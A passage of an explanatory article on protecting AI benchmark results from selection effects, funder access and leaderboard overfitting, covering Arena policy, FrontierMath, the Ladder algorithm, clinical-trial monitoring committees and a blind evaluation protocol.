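| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
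| List every retired model | Public list |

Developers can no longer stop the test of a public model once it has begun. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. The developer couldn't have used these fresh votes to select the model, so they dilute any excess in the score that came from selection. If 2,000 fresh votes join 1,000 old ones, an excess of 22 points shrinks to about seven. Discarding the old votes would remove the excess, but the policy doesn't specify whether Arena does this. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for the public test, but the October version omits this.

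### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Arena's rules still don't require anyone to publish how many variants a developer tried, so readers can't correct for that number. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead would no longer hold.

One of Yang and Chen's examples is the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. Its lead is 2.61 standard errors, for a one-sided p-value of 0.0045. Under the Bonferroni method, the lead would remain significant if the developer had tried up to 11 variants, because 0.05 / 0.0045 is about 11. But variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, so 11 variants provide fewer than 11 independent chances of a lucky score.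 If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of at least 0.56, the lead remains significant with up to 17 variants, or eight after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. Either way, it would not be significant with 27 variants, a number Yang and Chen take from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena. They have no evidence of how many variants anyone tried for this leaderboard.

In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 variants are equivalent to between five and 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation. The correlation is easy to get wrong. In one family of five fine-tuned models, it was 0.90 across individual questions but only 0.46 between overall scores, which gave equal weight to a large general test and a mathematics test with only 1,319 questions. The smaller test produced 91% of the random error, and the models agreed less on it. An auditor who used 0.90 for the overall scores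 would make leads look safer than they are. But the right figure also depends on what counts as the random sample. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the general test instead of single questions, the correlation between overall scores rose to 0.92.

Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 failed an ordinary 5% test before any correction for hidden variants. The leaderboard held 395 models and the median lead was only 0.17 standard errors, which helps explain why so many failed. Readers would have had no good reason to trust the order of those 391 pairs even if every developer had entered only one model. Hidden variants matter for the few leads that are large enough to pass the ordinary test.

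The method assumes that the developer fixed its list of variants before seeing any benchmark results. It doesn't cover a developer who uses each score to design the next variant. Yang and Chen therefore suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for both the number of variants and a record of how they fixed the list.

### Scoring a model after a search

A developer who has tried many prompts can avoid reporting an inflated score by measuring it on questions not used in the search. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SIREN. The developer first searches for good prompts on one set of questions and freezes a shortlist. SIREN then randomly splits a separate pool of questions in half. It uses the shortlisted prompts' scores on one half to weight each prompt, then measures the weighted average score on the other half. It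 repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. Its confidence interval accounts for chance variation in both the weighting and the final scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 models on mathematics and law questions, using two search methods and four search budgets. The best prompt's reported score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of that value.

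Only part of that gap is due to luck in picking the winner. The reference value uses SIREN's weights, which were almost equal in these experiments. For example, two prompts that scored 40% and 30% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The reference is close to the average of the shortlist, while most developers would deploy the best prompt and get some real benefit from it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can reflect both causes. A developer who will deploy a single prompt can instead choose it on one half of the pool and report its score on the other half.

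### FrontierMath and its funder

Methods like these need questions that the developer has not seen, and a funder may own them. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had funded it, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model.

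When Epoch AI named OpenAI as the funder of FrontierMath, it did not explain what OpenAI could see. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to both the problems and their solutions. Epoch was still preparing a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions.

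In a reply in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. This promise is useful but incomplete, since a developer can also use the problems to choose between variants of a model. But the contract left Epoch free to test any model and publish the results. Without that freedom, a funder could block a result it disliked.

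By the time of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the holdout covered part of every tier. OpenAI could see all 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, it could see 28 of 48 problems with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved these shares:

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch withholds the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
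| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The differences point in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see, solving ten of those 20 compared with five of the 28 that OpenAI could see.

These results don't clearly show that access helped, but they could easily miss a benefit. Tiers 1 to 3 have only 53 withheld solutions, so access would have to raise the score by about 21 points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. One set may also be harder than the other. Epoch could check this by comparing the scores of other developers' models on the two sets, because those developers had no access to either.

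In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath Tier 4 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A developer with the solutions can also benefit from errors by reporting those that lower its own model's score and ignoring those that lower its rivals' scores. An evaluator can prevent this by rechecking every problem, not only the disputed ones.

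### The Ladder

Even when the questions stay secret, exact scores reveal something about the answers. Suppose a developer knows nothing about a hidden test of 2,500 yes-or-no questions. It submits 500 random answer sheets and learns each one's score. It reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that all the sheets are slightly better than chance. It then combines the sheets by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 64% on this test and 50% on any other.

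The Ladder, an algorithm that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt published in 2015, limits this by showing fewer scores. The operator sets a margin in advance. A submission changes the displayed score only if it beats the current one by more than the margin, and the operator then rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the developer sees the old score again. With a margin of two points, a series of submissions might go like this:

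| Submission | Score on the hidden test | Score needed | Score displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | none | 60% |
| 2 | 61.5% | above 62% | 60% |
| 3 | 62.6% | above 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 63.9% | above 64% | 62% |
| 5 | 61.8% | above 64% | 62% |
| 6 | 64.8% | above 64% | 64% |

Submission 4 was better than submission 3, and submission 5 was worse, but the developer sees 62% each time and can't tell which changes helped. The random answer sheets would barely raise the displayed score. If the board showed 50%, about one sheet in 44 would beat 52% by luck and raise the display to 52%. After that, only about one in 30,000 would beat 54%. Of the 500 sheets, the developer could identify only one as slightly lucky, instead of getting a useful score for each.

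The Ladder also hides small real improvements. A smaller margin would show more of them but make luck easier to exploit, so the margin should depend on the number of hidden questions. The Ladder does not protect against a developer who already has the questions and answers.

### Hidden tests and outside auditors

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning benchmarks whose scores developers often quote when they launch a model. Under its ARC Prize Verified programme, it recognises only scores from its own official tests on hidden tasks (ARC Prize, 2025). An outside panel of academics audits the testing process and helps write public guidance on it.

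ARC Prize announced the programme together with donations from five AI laboratories for its next benchmark. It said donations do not affect testing or scores, and that the donors had agreed to its standard testing policy. The panel makes favouritism riskier, but an audit of the method can still miss a problem in a single run.

Hidden tasks can also leak during the test. A proprietary model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the evaluator has to send the questions there. In preliminary tests for First Proof's second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues used only services that promised not to retain data, and left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was not available on those terms. First Proof published the problems nine days after testing ended, so the problems had to stay secret only briefly.

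First Proof has accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which make models it might test. It spends the money on creating problems and assessing solutions, including research funding for referees, but does not use it to pay its editors or directors. The mathematicians who contributed problems had to agree not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026. These rules keep the donors' money away from the people who decide the verdicts. They can't stop a donor from withdrawing its support after a bad result, so it helps to have several funders, including some with no model in the test.

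### The committee between the data and the sponsor

Clinical trials have a more formal way to keep results from the sponsor, the company that pays for the trial. FDA's edition of the E20 draft describes it for trials that may change partway through. An independent group of statisticians, preferably from outside the sponsor, analyses the comparative data and reports to an independent data monitoring committee. The committee applies the planned rule and recommends, for example, continuing the trial or enlarging it. Designated sponsor staff who do not work on the trial then carry out the recommendation without seeing the results.

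If the committee recommends stopping early, the sponsor may see the key results before deciding whether to stop. A sponsor that wants any other access needs a compelling reason, and must limit the number of people involved and record who saw what. FDA strongly recommends withholding group results from the sponsor even when participants know which treatment they are getting, as they do in most trials of AI assistance. In a small AI evaluation, one outside statistician can take the committee's place.

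The choice of sample size can reveal the results. Suppose A and B disagree on 21% of tasks, and the protocol sets the number of tasks to give 80% power for the measured gap between them. If the committee asks for about 1,020 tasks, anyone who knows the formula can work out that the gap is four points. If the protocol allows only two sizes, 750 and 1,500, a request for 1,500 reveals only that the gap is below about 4.7 points. FDA recommends coarse rules like this. It also suggests keeping the details in a confidential document and telling trial sites only that recruitment has not reached its target.

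Even a decision to continue reveals something about the results. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule for A and B, a team that continues after 400 tasks with 84 in dispute reveals that each model has won fewer than 53 of them. The team cannot avoid revealing this, but it gives little indication of which model is ahead.

### Helping a model run without showing its score

Developers also have good reasons to want access, because they know how to get the best performance from their models and an outside evaluator may not. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems, while Epoch's own test gave 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems, which could also explain some of the gap.

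Technical faults are another reason. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro, its software kept hitting time limits, so staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. The model solved 31% of Tier 4, compared with a previous record of 19%. A manual run may be the best available solution, but it treats one model differently from the rest. A protocol can allow for such problems without showing the developer any scores:

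1. Before the test, the evaluator gives every developer the same practice problems and the testing software. Each developer chooses its settings, and the evaluator records them.
2. During the test, the evaluator shares error messages and running times with the developer, but no scores or answers. A developer with the answers could grade them itself.
3. The protocol's rules on reruns and disputed tasks apply to every model, and whoever applies them does not know the results.
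4. The evaluator sets the publication date in advance. The developer may see the report shortly beforehand to correct factual errors, but it can't delay publication or change the headline metric.

When the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read the answers anyway. The evaluator then also needs an agreement that the developer will not store or inspect them.

Tests for dangerous abilities need a further safeguard because the developer may prefer a low score. It could choose weak settings or leave a fault unreported, which would make the model look safer than it is. The evaluator should let an independent team try to raise the score, and base the safety claim on the highest score obtained.
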